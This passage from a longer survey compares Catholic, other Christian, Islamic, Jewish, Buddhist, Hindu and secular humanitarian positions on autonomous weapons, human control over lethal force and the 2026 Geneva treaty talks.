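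Several just war scholars deny that Leo rejected the theory. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026), the moral theologian Tobias Winright links the phrase about self-defence to the Catechism's "strict conditions for legitimate defense", which the Catechism identifies as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. He also finds that the encyclical uses just war criteria: last resort in paragraph 197, the protection of non-combatants in 199 and proportionality in 203. The just war scholar Gregory Reichberg made the same observation. He also told katolsk.no (2026), a Norwegian Catholic site, that readers of the encyclical first have to ask what Leo means by "war".

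The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, reads Leo more precisely. He thinks the principles stand, and that Leo considers outdated only their use to permit anything beyond strict defence, especially if it makes war an ordinary instrument of policy. Winright agrees on the substance but would have chosen a different word. He cites the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who said of the atrocities of the Second World War that violating the Ten Commandments does not make them any less binding.

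Leo's note 182 to the sentence supports Feser. He quotes Francis's remark that governments have "ostensibly" justified every war of recent decades. He accepts that the Catechism allows military defence under rigorous conditions, but complains that people stretch this right to cover "preventive" attacks, or acts of war likely to do more harm than they prevent. This complaint about misuse leaves the conditions in place, although Leo does not explain there why misuse should make a theory out of date.

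Defenders of the sentence also point to earlier popes. In *Popes and wars in the contemporary era*, an April editorial that predates the encyclical, Tornielli (2026) recalled that in 1963 John XXIII found it almost impossible to see war as an instrument of justice in the atomic age. The Catholic Herald cites Pius XII, who in 1944 said the idea of war as an "apt and proportionate" solution to international conflicts was out of date. Catholic Culture replies that just war theory never recommended war as an apt way to settle disputes, only as a last resort.

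Anna Rowlands, a theologian who helped to present the encyclical, said in Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* (2026) that the Church had not rejected the just war tradition. She pointed out that Leo and many American bishops had used its criteria to argue against the war in Iran. She said that "just war theory plus" is needed, with further tests for a time when technology speeds up decisions and makes violence impersonal.

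Archbishop Timothy Broglio, the bishop responsible for American service personnel, judged the Iran war unjust before the encyclical appeared. *Not Sponsored by the Lord*, from the partisan newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that he said so shortly before Easter. A military chaplain who tells soldiers that a war is unjust needs some standard for judging it, whatever the Church calls that standard.

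The cardinals discussed the question at a meeting with Leo on 26 and 27 June, although the Catholic Herald reports that officials had removed it from the original schedule. Cardinal Víctor Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine department, said that legitimate defence needed a stricter definition because it had become a pretext for hugely disproportionate interventions. According to Aleteia's *Para los cardenales, la "guerra justa" ya no es tan justa* (2026), the cardinals preferred to speak of a right to "proportionate defence".

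Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington used the strongest language, saying the Church had come to recognise that "basically no war is just", though he added that military force is sometimes morally legitimate. Catholic News Service's *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory* also reports that he dropped the term "just war" because governments treat its criteria as elastic. Some cardinals wanted to issue a joint statement supporting Leo, but set the idea aside because not all of their colleagues were there.

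Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. McElroy and Winright both allow some use of force under strict conditions, and both want governments to stop abusing those conditions. It is less clear whether wars fought to rescue other people are permitted, since self-defence "in the strictest sense" would, read literally, exclude them. Yet John Paul II taught in 2000 that disarming an aggressor who threatens a civilian population can be a duty when peaceful means have failed. Leo himself told Italian soldiers in March that Christians in the armed forces defend the weak and serve on international missions, according to Catholic Connect's *Only United in Love Can We Overcome the Constant Threats of War* (2026).

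The matter was still unsettled in November. *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* (Mathis, 2026) described Leo as rethinking the doctrine. On 25 November, days after the Geneva conference closed, Leo said that governments cannot be denied "legitimate defense", according to Angelus News' *In the face of war, there is no room for resignation*.

### Whether the bar on machine killing needs just war theory

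A just war thinker can accept the Church's ban on machines deciding to kill without giving anything up, but can derive it only by adding the premises about conscience and moral judgement. The theory's rules on conduct forbid attacks on civilians, and Leo repeats that rule in paragraph 199 when he writes that target selection must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. A machine that reliably told soldiers from civilians would satisfy this rule, and the Church would still object. Aquinas's condition of right intention does not establish the ban either, even though machines intend nothing. He applied the condition to the people who wage war, and a commander who launches a munition can have as good an intention as one who fires a rifle.

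A pacifist does not need those premises, because a rule against all killing already covers killing by machines. Pacifists may still campaign for a ban on machines deciding to kill, because governments could accept it sooner than disarmament. But the ban makes a moral difference only for people who think that some killing is permissible. If Leo had stopped believing that force can be legitimate, he would have had little reason to set conditions for using AI in war.

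The dispute over just war theory matters more for the argument that autonomy makes war easier, because that argument relies on the principle of last resort. If all of just war theory were obsolete, Leo would need another basis for that principle. On Feser's reading he does not need one, because Leo keeps last resort as a condition for legitimate defence.

### What a Catholic officer or engineer is told to do

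Catholics may serve in the armed forces. On 24 August Leo told a delegation of Portuguese soldiers that they had a "noble mission" to defend their country's sovereignty and the rule of law. The Catholic Herald took this as evidence that those who had read the encyclical as pacifist were wrong. Leo also held up the centurion of Capernaum, a Roman officer in the Gospels, as a model of obedience, discipline and responsibility.

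The Catechism holds that blind obedience does not excuse people who carry out orders contrary to the universal principles of the law of nations. Leo's rule against delegating lethal force applies to officers personally, so those who use decision-support software must judge each proposed strike and may not simply pass it on. The Vatican departments warn people against depending too much on AI for their decisions.

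The guidance is less specific for an officer whose superiors allow too little time to judge, say ten seconds per target. Leo's criteria do not settle whether the officer should refuse the order, ask for a transfer, or stay and press for a slower procedure.

The Vatican departments give engineers more general instructions. They hold that responsibility for a system begins with those who develop and produce it, and that those who use it share that responsibility. They want algorithms to be secure, robust and transparent, and they ask people to examine the means a technology uses as well as its purpose. A Catholic engineer therefore should not design a weapon meant to select and kill people on its own, but may work on early-warning systems.

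Most military software lies between these two. Suppose an engineer writes a program that recognises launcher lorries in drone footage, for officers who will check every result, and the customer later installs it in a loitering munition. Catholic moral theology has an older doctrine on cooperation in wrongdoing, under which blame depends on whether the helper shared the wrongdoer's aim, how closely the help contributed to the act, and how serious the helper's reason was. An engineer who neither intended nor expected the second use would probably be free of blame. That argument is weaker if the customer already makes loitering munitions, and Leo warned in November that people can quickly use for attack what they built for defence.

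## Other churches and other religions

Few religions have a leader who, like the pope, can set out teaching for a whole worldwide church. Most reach their positions through councils, votes, petitions and scholars' opinions, which differ a good deal in authority. A resolution that a church assembly passes is an official position, even if most members never hear of it. A rabbi or monk who signs a petition commits nobody else. When a scholar works out what Islamic or Jewish law implies for a weapon, other scholars are free to disagree.

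### The World Council of Churches

The World Council of Churches (WCC), founded in 1948, is a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches. By its own count, it has 356 churches with more than 580 million members (*WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*, 2026). The Catholic Church cooperates with the WCC but is not a member.

In November 2013, six months before Archbishop Tomasi addressed the Geneva experts, the World Council of Churches (WCC) recommended that governments support a pre-emptive ban on robotic weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, according to the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. Sight Magazine's *World Council of Churches calls for an end to statelessness* reports that in November 2019 the WCC's executive committee called such weapons "fundamentally objectionable and unconscionable" and asked member churches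 to press their governments for a ban. The WCC joined the Stop Killer Robots coalition the same year. In 2021 it published a campaign guide for congregations, available in six languages. The United Church of Canada's *Mission & Service partner urges banning killer robots* reports that the Anglican Bishop of Coventry, Christopher Cocksworth, wrote the foreword and called the weapons a "unique menace". His judgement did not commit the Church of England.

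In his *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council*, Jerry Pillay explained what the WCC means by "meaningful human control". People must be able to interrupt a system at any stage. Operators must fully understand its capabilities, its limits and the possible consequences of using it. Human beings must answer for any harm it does, whether they made the weapon, commanded its use or governed the state that deployed it.

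Pillay's demand that a person be able to interrupt an attack would rule out a loitering munition that has lost its video link. A supervised munition could still be acceptable, even if nobody chose its target, because the operator could call off the dive. Here Pillay seems to ask for less than Leo XIV, whose rule against delegating lethal force suggests that a person should choose the target. Pillay's demand for full understanding is harder to meet, because neural networks are so opaque that the operator of any weapon relying on one might fall short.

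In June 2026 the WCC went well beyond autonomous weapons by signing a civil society text, which Amnesty International published as *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). The signatories want companies and states to halt the use of AI, including decision-support systems and large language models, in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They say a human in the loop cannot at present solve the problem, because review at the speed of these systems risks becoming a rubber stamp. They also wrote that a decision to kill must never come down to accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation.

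For the officer who approves or rejects suspected rocket launchers, this rule is much stricter than the Holy See's. The Holy See wants the officer to have a real chance to refuse a recommendation, whereas the WCC and its co-signatories would take the software away. They left some room for change by writing that control and accountability are impossible with these technologies "in their current form". Pillay, by contrast, holds that machines can never acquire moral reasoning or empathy. Peter Prove, who directs the WCC's commission on international affairs, spoke of weapons that operate without meaningful human control when he explained the signature, which is the council's older concern. He gave no separate reason for stopping decision-support software, though the Catholic argument from moral judgement could be one.

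The council is also more sceptical of war itself than most of the Catholics who argued over Leo's remark on just war. Its executive committee reaffirmed in *WCC executive committee calls churches to work for peace* (2026) that "war is contrary to God's will" and told churches to repudiate misleading theologies used to justify it.

WCC committees cannot decide what each member church teaches. The Russian Orthodox Church has long been a member, yet its head, Patriarch Kirill, has publicly supported Russia's war in Ukraine. Orthodox theologians also approach killing in war differently from Aquinas. *For the Life of the World*, a 2020 social document from the Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople, denies that the Orthodox Church ever developed a just war theory, but accepts that force is sometimes a tragic necessity. In the fourth century, Basil of Caesarea advised soldiers who had killed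 in battle to abstain from communion for three years. An Orthodox case against autonomous weapons could start from the idea that even a defensible killing leaves someone with a need to repent, since after a machine's strike perhaps nobody would regard the killing as theirs.

Kolade Fadahunsi, a Nigerian Methodist, made nearly the same point in Geneva in August 2024, at a meeting that the World Council of Churches' *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* describes. He cited the commandment against killing and asked who bears the sin if a machine kills without human control.

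### Southern Baptists and other evangelicals

In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention in the United States, released its *AI Evangelical Statement of Principles*. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed it, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear (Christianity Today, 2019). The statement begins by affirming, as Catholics do, that God made every person in his image, with equal worth and moral agency.

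In the article on war, the signatories are noticeably more hopeful about military AI than Leo is. They think it may reduce the loss of life and better protect non-combatants. According to the text published by the ERLC, they want love of neighbour and the principles of just war to govern its use. They say that any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables needs "human oversight or review", and that legitimate authorities must continually review the underlying data and decision-making. They hold people fully morally responsible for whatever the system does.

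So they allow military AI as long as people stay responsible. They apparently allow even weapons that find their own targets, since they write of lethal action "conducted" by AI. They require only oversight "or" review. An operator with an abort button exercises oversight, but an officer who reviews the recording the next morning would also satisfy the wording, although nobody could have prevented the death. This would not satisfy Leo, who requires lethal force to stay under human control while people are using it.

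The signatories also deny that anyone can delegate "human agency or moral culpability in war" to AI. They mean that people remain to blame whatever they hand over, so a commander can agree with them and still launch the munition. Leo's similar-sounding ban, by contrast, forbids officers to delegate lethal force.

Another article could support a stricter evangelical rule. In it, the signatories say that AI should never receive the governing authority that God has granted to humans alone, and they cite Romans 13, where the ruler bears the sword. If that authority includes deciding whom to kill, no machine may do so. The signatories did not draw this conclusion in their article on war.

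Southern Baptists voted as a denomination in 2023 for a resolution that called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, according to the Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*. That phrase is too general to guide a commander. The convention adopted eleven resolutions in June 2026, and the one on digital life defends in-person worship, according to Baptist Press (2026). The detailed rules on war therefore come from a group of leaders, not a vote of the convention.

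Other evangelicals have used just war theory to defend military AI. Christianity Today's *Google employees protest AI weapons. Christians might too* argues that AI can make long-range missiles and drones more accurate and so prevent accidental killings of the innocent. It also argues for keeping a human in the loop, so it supports better targeting more than autonomy. *What will we do when AI goes to war?*, in the same magazine, warns that leaders in Washington and elsewhere will be tempted to excuse unethical uses of AI as a necessary evil. It discusses a US defence official named Moore, who suggested that an algorithm that never gets tired or hungry might make some decisions about lethal force better than a frightened young soldier, though he wanted the ethical groundwork done first.

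### Islamic, Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu rules

The classical rules of these traditions predate computers by many centuries, so people can apply them to autonomous weapons only by analogy. These analogies do not all support the same conclusion.

Muslim jurists begin with the Qur'an's command to fight those who fight them and not to transgress (2:190), and with reports that Muhammad forbade killing women and children. Jurists disagreed about why women and children are protected. Most thought it was because they do not fight, which would also protect an old man or a monk. A view associated with the ninth-century jurist al-Shafi'i allowed attacks on some enemy men who took no part in the fighting. On the majority view, whether a person may be attacked depends on their conduct, and a target profile based on heat and shape is a poor guide to conduct.

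The Qur'an also tells fighters to investigate before they strike, and not to turn away a person who offers peace (4:94). In a well-known report, a young commander, Usama ibn Zayd, killed an enemy who, with a sword over him, had declared himself a Muslim. When Usama explained that the man had spoken only out of fear, Muhammad asked whether he had split open the man's heart to find out. A jurist could conclude that an attacker must honour even a doubtful surrender, but a munition that homes in on heat cannot detect one.

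Classical Islamic law's treatment of intention gives defenders of autonomous weapons some support. Jurists let armies use catapults against a fortress with women and children inside, provided that the attackers aimed at the fighters, and a commander who launches a loitering munition can also intend to hit only fighters. But the Qur'an requires someone who kills a believer by mistake to pay compensation and perform an act of atonement, such as two months of fasting (4:92). Good intentions do not remove this obligation, which falls on a human being.

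The closest analogies in Jewish law concern agency. The Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law, contains the rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing. If one man sends another to commit a crime, the man who commits it is liable, because he should have obeyed God rather than the sender. Two rabbis limit this rule in the tractate Bava Metzia, in a discussion of whether a courtyard can act as its owner's agent in a theft. Ravina applied it only to agents whom the law binds, and Rav Sama only to agents who can choose whether to act. The law does not bind a munition and, on the usual view of machines, a munition does not choose, so under either limit the commander who sends it is liable and cannot use the rule to blame the machine.

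It is less clear what the sender is liable for. Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish disputed whether someone who lights a fire that spreads is like an archer, who does the damage himself, or like the owner of an animal that gets loose. If a loitering munition is like the arrow, the commander has killed, but if it is like the animal, the commander has failed to guard something dangerous, which is a different and lesser wrong.

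Jewish law also permits killing a "pursuer" who is about to murder someone, but a rescuer who kills the pursuer when wounding him would have been enough is guilty. Somebody has to judge at that moment how much force is necessary. Authorities disagree about whether this rule applies to soldiers in war. The duty to save life overrides nearly every other commandment, though not the prohibition of murder. This duty strongly supports the use of guns that shoot down incoming rockets, and gives some support to any weapon that spares soldiers' lives.

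Buddhists undertake not to kill living beings, and the Buddha identified karma with intention. Commentators in the Theravada school, the main form of Buddhism in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia, require five things for a complete act of killing: a living being, knowledge that it is alive, the intention to kill it, an effort, and its death. They count setting a trap or giving an order as an effort. A commander who sends a munition into a zone wanting the people there to die therefore cannot blame the munition for killing them. Later Mahayana writers told of a ship's captain who killed a robber to save five hundred passengers and accepted the karmic burden out of compassion. Buddhists disagree about how far the story excuses violence, but on either reading it depends on the captain's willingness to bear that burden, which a machine cannot have.

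Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, has done much of the Buddhist campaigning on autonomous weapons. At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, its representative, Hayley Ramsay-Jones, focused on bias in algorithms and warned of lethal consequences for marginalised groups. A secular campaigner could make the same argument, but she based it on her movement's respect for the life of oneself and others. She was speaking for that movement rather than for Buddhists in general.

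Hindu texts teach both non-harm and a warrior's duty to fight. The *Laws of Manu* forbids a warrior to strike anyone who is asleep, disarmed, only watching, or joining his hands in surrender. These protections depend on what a person is doing, as they do for most Muslim jurists. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the god Krishna tells the archer Arjuna to do his duty in battle without attachment to the result. Gandhi read that battle as a struggle within the soul, while the nationalist leader Bal Gangadhar Tilak read the text as a call to act in the world, so Hindus can draw opposite lessons from it about weapons. An episode in the *Mahabharata*, the epic that contains the *Gita*, is more relevant to human control over weapons. Arjuna and his enemy Ashwatthama both release weapons that could destroy the world, and sages order them to call the weapons back. Arjuna recalls his, but Ashwatthama cannot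 and turns his on the unborn children of Arjuna's family.

### What the signatories of joint texts commit themselves to

Believers from several of these traditions have signed texts together. The Dutch peace organisation PAX opened the first, the *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, for signature in February 2014. Its signatories ask all governments to work towards a ban on developing, producing and using such weapons. They argue that the machines will not be able to tell combatants from civilians, that leaders will go to war more easily, and that nobody, including the programmer and the commander, could be held legally responsible for a wrongful death. A list of signatories from May 2015 includes the former Anglican archbishop of Cape Town Desmond Tutu, the Latin Patriarch of Jerusalem, a rabbi from The Hague and a Theravada monk.

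They also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although the Harpy already existed. They must have meant more capable machines, and the campaign has been ambiguous on this point ever since. The WCC was still asking for a "pre-emptive" ban in 2026.

In a joint statement, the World Council of Churches (2021), Soka Gakkai International and Pax Christi Northern California extended the concern to policing and border control. They based their objection less on the machines' errors than on the nature of killing by machine. They held that meeting human suffering face to face keeps warfare humane, which is also an argument against artillery and remotely piloted drones.

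By May 2023 the demand was more specific. The Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2023) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and for regulation of weapons with limited autonomy. This could allow a ship's missile defences, which a ban on all "fully autonomous" weapons might have prohibited. The proposal is close to what the Red Cross wants and to the ban the Holy See seeks.

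Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes its fifteen endorsers as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations. Most are Christian groups or national branches of the secular campaign. The Muslim organisation seems to be the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization, a Pakistani association whose chief executive, Raza Shah Khan, also spoke in Geneva in 2024. It is not a body of jurists, and its endorsement is not a ruling in Islamic law.

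The Rome Call for AI Ethics has far more prominent signatories but does not mention weapons. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute, first signed it on 28 February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. The text in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) contains six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. On responsibility, the signatories agree that someone must always answer for what a machine does. A weapons manufacturer could accept all six principles. According to the joint statement that the WCC signed, Microsoft has for years supplied data storage and processing to US military programmes, which the Call does not expressly forbid.

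On 10 July 2024 religious leaders signed the Call in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions and sixteen new signatories, and says the Call represents most people in the world because all the major religions have now signed it. This claim is too strong, because a leader's signature does not show what millions of believers think or bind them. An addendum issued at the same event applies the six principles to generative AI and again leaves out weapons.

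Only a separate document, the *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* (2024), mentions weapons. The participants express "grave concerns" about lethal autonomous weapons and about leaving the use of nuclear weapons to the judgement of AI. They ask the world to ensure that AI serves only the good of humanity, and to avoid using it "to harm or destroy life". Taken literally, that would exclude AI from every weapon and every target list, which is more than the Catholic Church asks. But the participants did not propose a treaty or define what governments should stop. Pope Francis was more specific, asking them in a message to press for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*.

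The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the interreligious commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate were two of the four bodies that organised the event and presented the appeal. Muslim and Jewish institutions have therefore endorsed a joint warning about these weapons, although neither was giving a legal ruling by doing so.

### Where the traditions agree and disagree

Nearly everyone quoted here believes that a human being must answer for a killing and that a machine cannot, even though they disagree about whether war is ever right. A Theravada commentator bases this belief on intention, a Talmudic commentator on the law of agency, and a Southern Baptist on the idea that humans are made in the image of God. The belief therefore does not depend on the Catholic account of the soul.

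They disagree about what this requires before the strike. The evangelical signatories require only oversight or review. Pillay wants people to be able to interrupt the weapon, Leo wants lethal force to stay under responsible human control, and the signatories of the June 2026 statement want AI out of targeting for now. A navy could probably meet the evangelical standard with equipment it already has, while an army would have to switch off software it uses every day to meet the June standard.

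The positions also differ on saving lives. The evangelicals treat better protection of civilians as a reason to use military AI, and the Jewish duty to save life could support their argument. The interfaith signatories of 2014 expected more civilian deaths, so they did not have to consider a weapon that caused fewer. The signatories of 2021 and 2023 objected for reasons that would still apply to such a weapon.

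The World Council of Churches has an official position, which its governing bodies have repeated for more than a decade. Southern Baptists have a statement by leaders that includes an article on war, and a separate general resolution on AI. Sunni Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism have no body that could adopt a position for all their followers. A government that wants religious support for an autonomous weapon, or for a ban, can therefore probably find a scholar in each of these traditions who will provide it.

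## The secular humanitarian case for binding limits

The secular organisations that campaign on autonomous weapons want much the same rules as the Holy See, though they cite no scripture. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* records that the ICRC has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits and recommended binding ones in May 2021. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of about 270 civil society organisations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has twice appealed to governments jointly with the ICRC's president. The ICRC's support matters a good deal to the campaigners. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* notes that in recent decades states have adopted no treaty banning or regulating a weapon without the ICRC's active engagement.

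### Two bans and a set of restrictions

The ICRC would first ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. It compares using one to firing blind. It has in mind weapons that keep learning after launch, and some swarms, whose members can behave together in ways nobody designed. It asks for prediction "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which leaves room for dispute. Because neural networks are opaque, the ban could cover most weapons that rely on them or few, depending on how strictly "explain" is read.

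The second ban covers weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording that would forbid states from developing or using a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one with a target profile that represents people. The quoted phrase comes from the law on landmines. States first restricted anti-personnel mines in 1980 and 1996, with rules on fencing and how long a mine stays active, among other things. Most states then decided these rules were not enough and banned the mines in 1997, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC wants to draw the same line between people and objects, so its proposed ban depends on what triggers the weapon.

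All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions. The commander from the earlier example, who sends a loitering munition into a zone ten kilometres across for two hours to find launcher lorries, would have to change the attack in several ways:

- Type of target: the commander swaps the lorry profile for that of a purpose-built missile launcher, which is military by nature. A farmer's lorry is now much less likely to set off a strike. The ICRC warns that a weapon looking for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks carrying civilians who are fleeing.
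- Duration: the munition searches for ten minutes instead of two hours, so the last reconnaissance pictures are still roughly accurate when it strikes.
- Area: a zone one kilometre across has a hundredth of the original area, and an analyst can check every road and building in it.
- Number of strikes: with a limit of one, the commander has to weigh the effects of a single explosion.
- Surroundings: the commander may use the munition only where there are no civilians or civilian property, which removes most of the harm that would be hardest to estimate.
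- Supervision: an operator watches through the munition's camera and calls off the dive if a bus appears. This does not improve the commander's forecast, but it lets someone act when the forecast proves wrong. If supervision is not feasible, the munition must be able to destroy or disable itself.

These limits would make the weapon much less useful to an army. Commanders usually send a munition to search because they don't know where the target is. If they can narrow the search to a square kilometre with no civilians in it, they could often use a piloted drone instead. The limits would reduce the usefulness of guns that defend warships at sea far less. The ICRC also proposes no figures for hours, kilometres or strikes, so unless negotiators added some, each army would decide for itself what counts as short or small.

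### Why the law needs a person's judgement

The ICRC bases these proposals mainly on the existing law of war. The duty of precaution binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC infers that people have to judge whether an attack is lawful. It accepts that software can do technical tasks such as measuring heat and shape. But distinction and proportionality also depend on circumstances that a target profile leaves out. Suppose an enemy has two identical radars. Destroying one just before an air raid may save several aircrews, while destroying the other a day after the raid may achieve very little. A bystander's death might be proportionate in the first case and excessive in the second, even though the munition detects the same signal in both.

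Two further rules strengthen the case. The law forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC thinks a swarm hunting people might break this rule by striking soldiers who were already wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also rejects speed as an excuse for skipping precautions. The law may require a commander to choose a different weapon if it is feasible to use and would let a person stop the strike or warn civilians.

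The legal argument is strong against a weapon that seeks out people in a city, but it does not quite justify a total ban on targeting people. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. It also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits current law imposes. Its proposed rules would add to that law, and it defends the ban on targeting people partly on ethical grounds. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, told governments that new rules had to supplement the law as well as clarify it, because of "fundamental ethical concerns".

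### Dignity without theology

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, contains the fullest secular version of the ethical argument. The report defines dignity as the inviolable worth of every person. It objects that a machine kills without being able to understand the value of a life, and that the machine's algorithms reduce the people it targets to data points. Campaigners call this reduction "digital dehumanisation".

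The first objection is incomplete, since an artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either. The difference must be that a gunner can consider whom the shell will hit, while nobody considers the particular person an autonomous weapon selects. This distinction works well for a sniper's bullet but less well for a barrage fired at map coordinates. The second objection avoids this difficulty because it concerns how the weapon selects people, and a barrage does not sort them by their heat or the way they move. Philosophers have raised other objections to the argument from dignity.

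Human Rights Watch takes roughly the same view of machines as the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, but without relying on the soul. It treats dignity as the basis of all human rights, which governments have already accepted in treaties. A diplomat from an officially atheist state can therefore use the argument, though the Church explains more fully why people have dignity.

### Police and borders

The rules on killing are much stricter outside war. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier on sight, but police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch doubts that an autonomous weapon could meet this standard, because it could not read tone of voice or facial expression as well as an officer can, and could not talk a frightened man into putting down a knife. People might also behave oddly when a robot confronts them, and the robot might mistake their fear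 for a threat.

At a protest, an autonomous weapon would have to distinguish peaceful demonstrators from violent ones. Even if it never fired, its presence could frighten people into staying home, which would weaken the right to peaceful assembly. Human Rights Watch also expects biased training data to put marginalised groups at greater risk, and thinks developing these weapons would probably require mass surveillance.

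The same standard applies at a border in peacetime. A gun tower that fired on anyone who climbed a fence would shoot a smuggler, a refugee or a lost child alike, though perhaps none of them would be endangering anyone's life.

In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, recommended that states not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless they establish that using them conforms with the right to life. A government that claims to have met this condition could still develop or operate such weapons. Human Rights Watch calls many of its concerns "intrinsic and immutable". The argument from dignity does not depend on the current state of technology, but the organisation's argument about reading people's behaviour partly does, as it acknowledges in places.

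A treaty negotiated in Geneva may not cover the police. Human Rights Watch reports that in September states narrowed the scope of the experts' text from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. The ICRC fears that weapons developed for war would spread to police, armed groups and criminals. Its proposed ban would help limit that spread even if the treaty never mentioned police, because it would forbid states from developing as well as using weapons that target people.

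### Can public conscience support a ban?

The Martens clause offers another way to base a legal argument on ethics, because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. If most people find it abhorrent for machines to select human targets, campaigners can argue that the clause gives this revulsion legal weight. In August 2024 the Holy See pointed to an intergovernmental conference in Vienna, and others like it, as signs of a growing "conscience publique" (public conscience). This is weak evidence, because the diplomats and specialists who attend such conferences are not a representative sample of the public. Opinion surveys are more direct evidence, though the answers may depend on how the questions are worded.

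Critics object that public conscience is too vague to ban anything. No court or assembly has the authority to declare what it requires, opinion differs between countries, and people change their minds, particularly in wartime. A commander needs to know before an attack whether a weapon is legal. The International Court of Justice cited the Martens Clause in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, but could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

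The reply is that public conscience gives states a reason to make a rule, and the treaty then defines it precisely. When governments banned landmines in 1997, they cited the role of public conscience in the preamble but defined the forbidden mines by what makes them explode. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people is just as specific and does not mention conscience.

The reply answers the charge of vagueness, but if a treaty is needed to make the demands of conscience precise, the Martens clause probably does not outlaw autonomous weapons by itself. States could then carry on with these weapons by staying out of the treaty, as the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of the landmine ban.

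### The appeals of 2026

In October 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, made their first joint appeal, asking governments to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They renewed the call on 25 August 2026, with that deadline almost certain to be missed. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously. They also said responsibility for errors would become harder to establish, and noted that some of the engineers who develop these systems were themselves asking for limits.

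ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the two organisations did not seek a blanket ban on autonomous weapons. It adds that neither had confirmed their use on the battlefield. This presumably refers to weapons that target people, since armed forces already use autonomous weapons against objects.

A week later the Geneva experts met to finish their text. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. She singled out a paragraph on human control that required a responsible chain of command, limits on the weapon's operation, a guarantee that only a human could change its targets or mission, and a way to switch it off. Docherty also wanted a ban on targeting people,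 which the draft lacked, and references to human rights law, but said these changes "can wait for negotiations".

This was a large concession, since Human Rights Watch had complained in January that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law, according to its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The ICRC made a similar choice, proposing additions while calling the draft a sufficient basis for talks. Both organisations evidently preferred a weak text under negotiation to a strong one that a single government could block. States then weakened the text further, partly by removing its reference to ethical considerations, but Human Rights Watch still considered it an adequate starting point. In November the review conference did not grant the negotiating mandate that both organisations had sought. Anews reports that the ICRC said it regretted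 this and repeated its call for the two bans.

### How close this is to the Holy See

| Question | Holy See | Secular humanitarian bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban |
| Other weapons to ban | Those likely to cause accidental human casualties | For the ICRC, unpredictable weapons; for Human Rights Watch, those without meaningful human control |
| Remaining autonomous weapons | Regulate | Regulate |
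| Until there is a treaty | Moratorium on development and use | Immediate negotiations, in the UN–ICRC appeal |
| Decision-support software | The user must have a real chance to refuse a recommendation | Outside the ICRC's proposals for this treaty |
| Main foundation | Conscience, and human beings made in God's image | The law of war, human rights and secular dignity |

The second row matters most in practice. A munition that will predictably kill one bystander passes the ICRC's predictability test, though the restriction on where weapons may be used would probably rule out the attack. The Holy See's clause would ban the munition outright. A swarm that behaves erratically over an empty desert would fail the ICRC's test, but the Holy See's clause might not cover it because nobody is there to be hurt.

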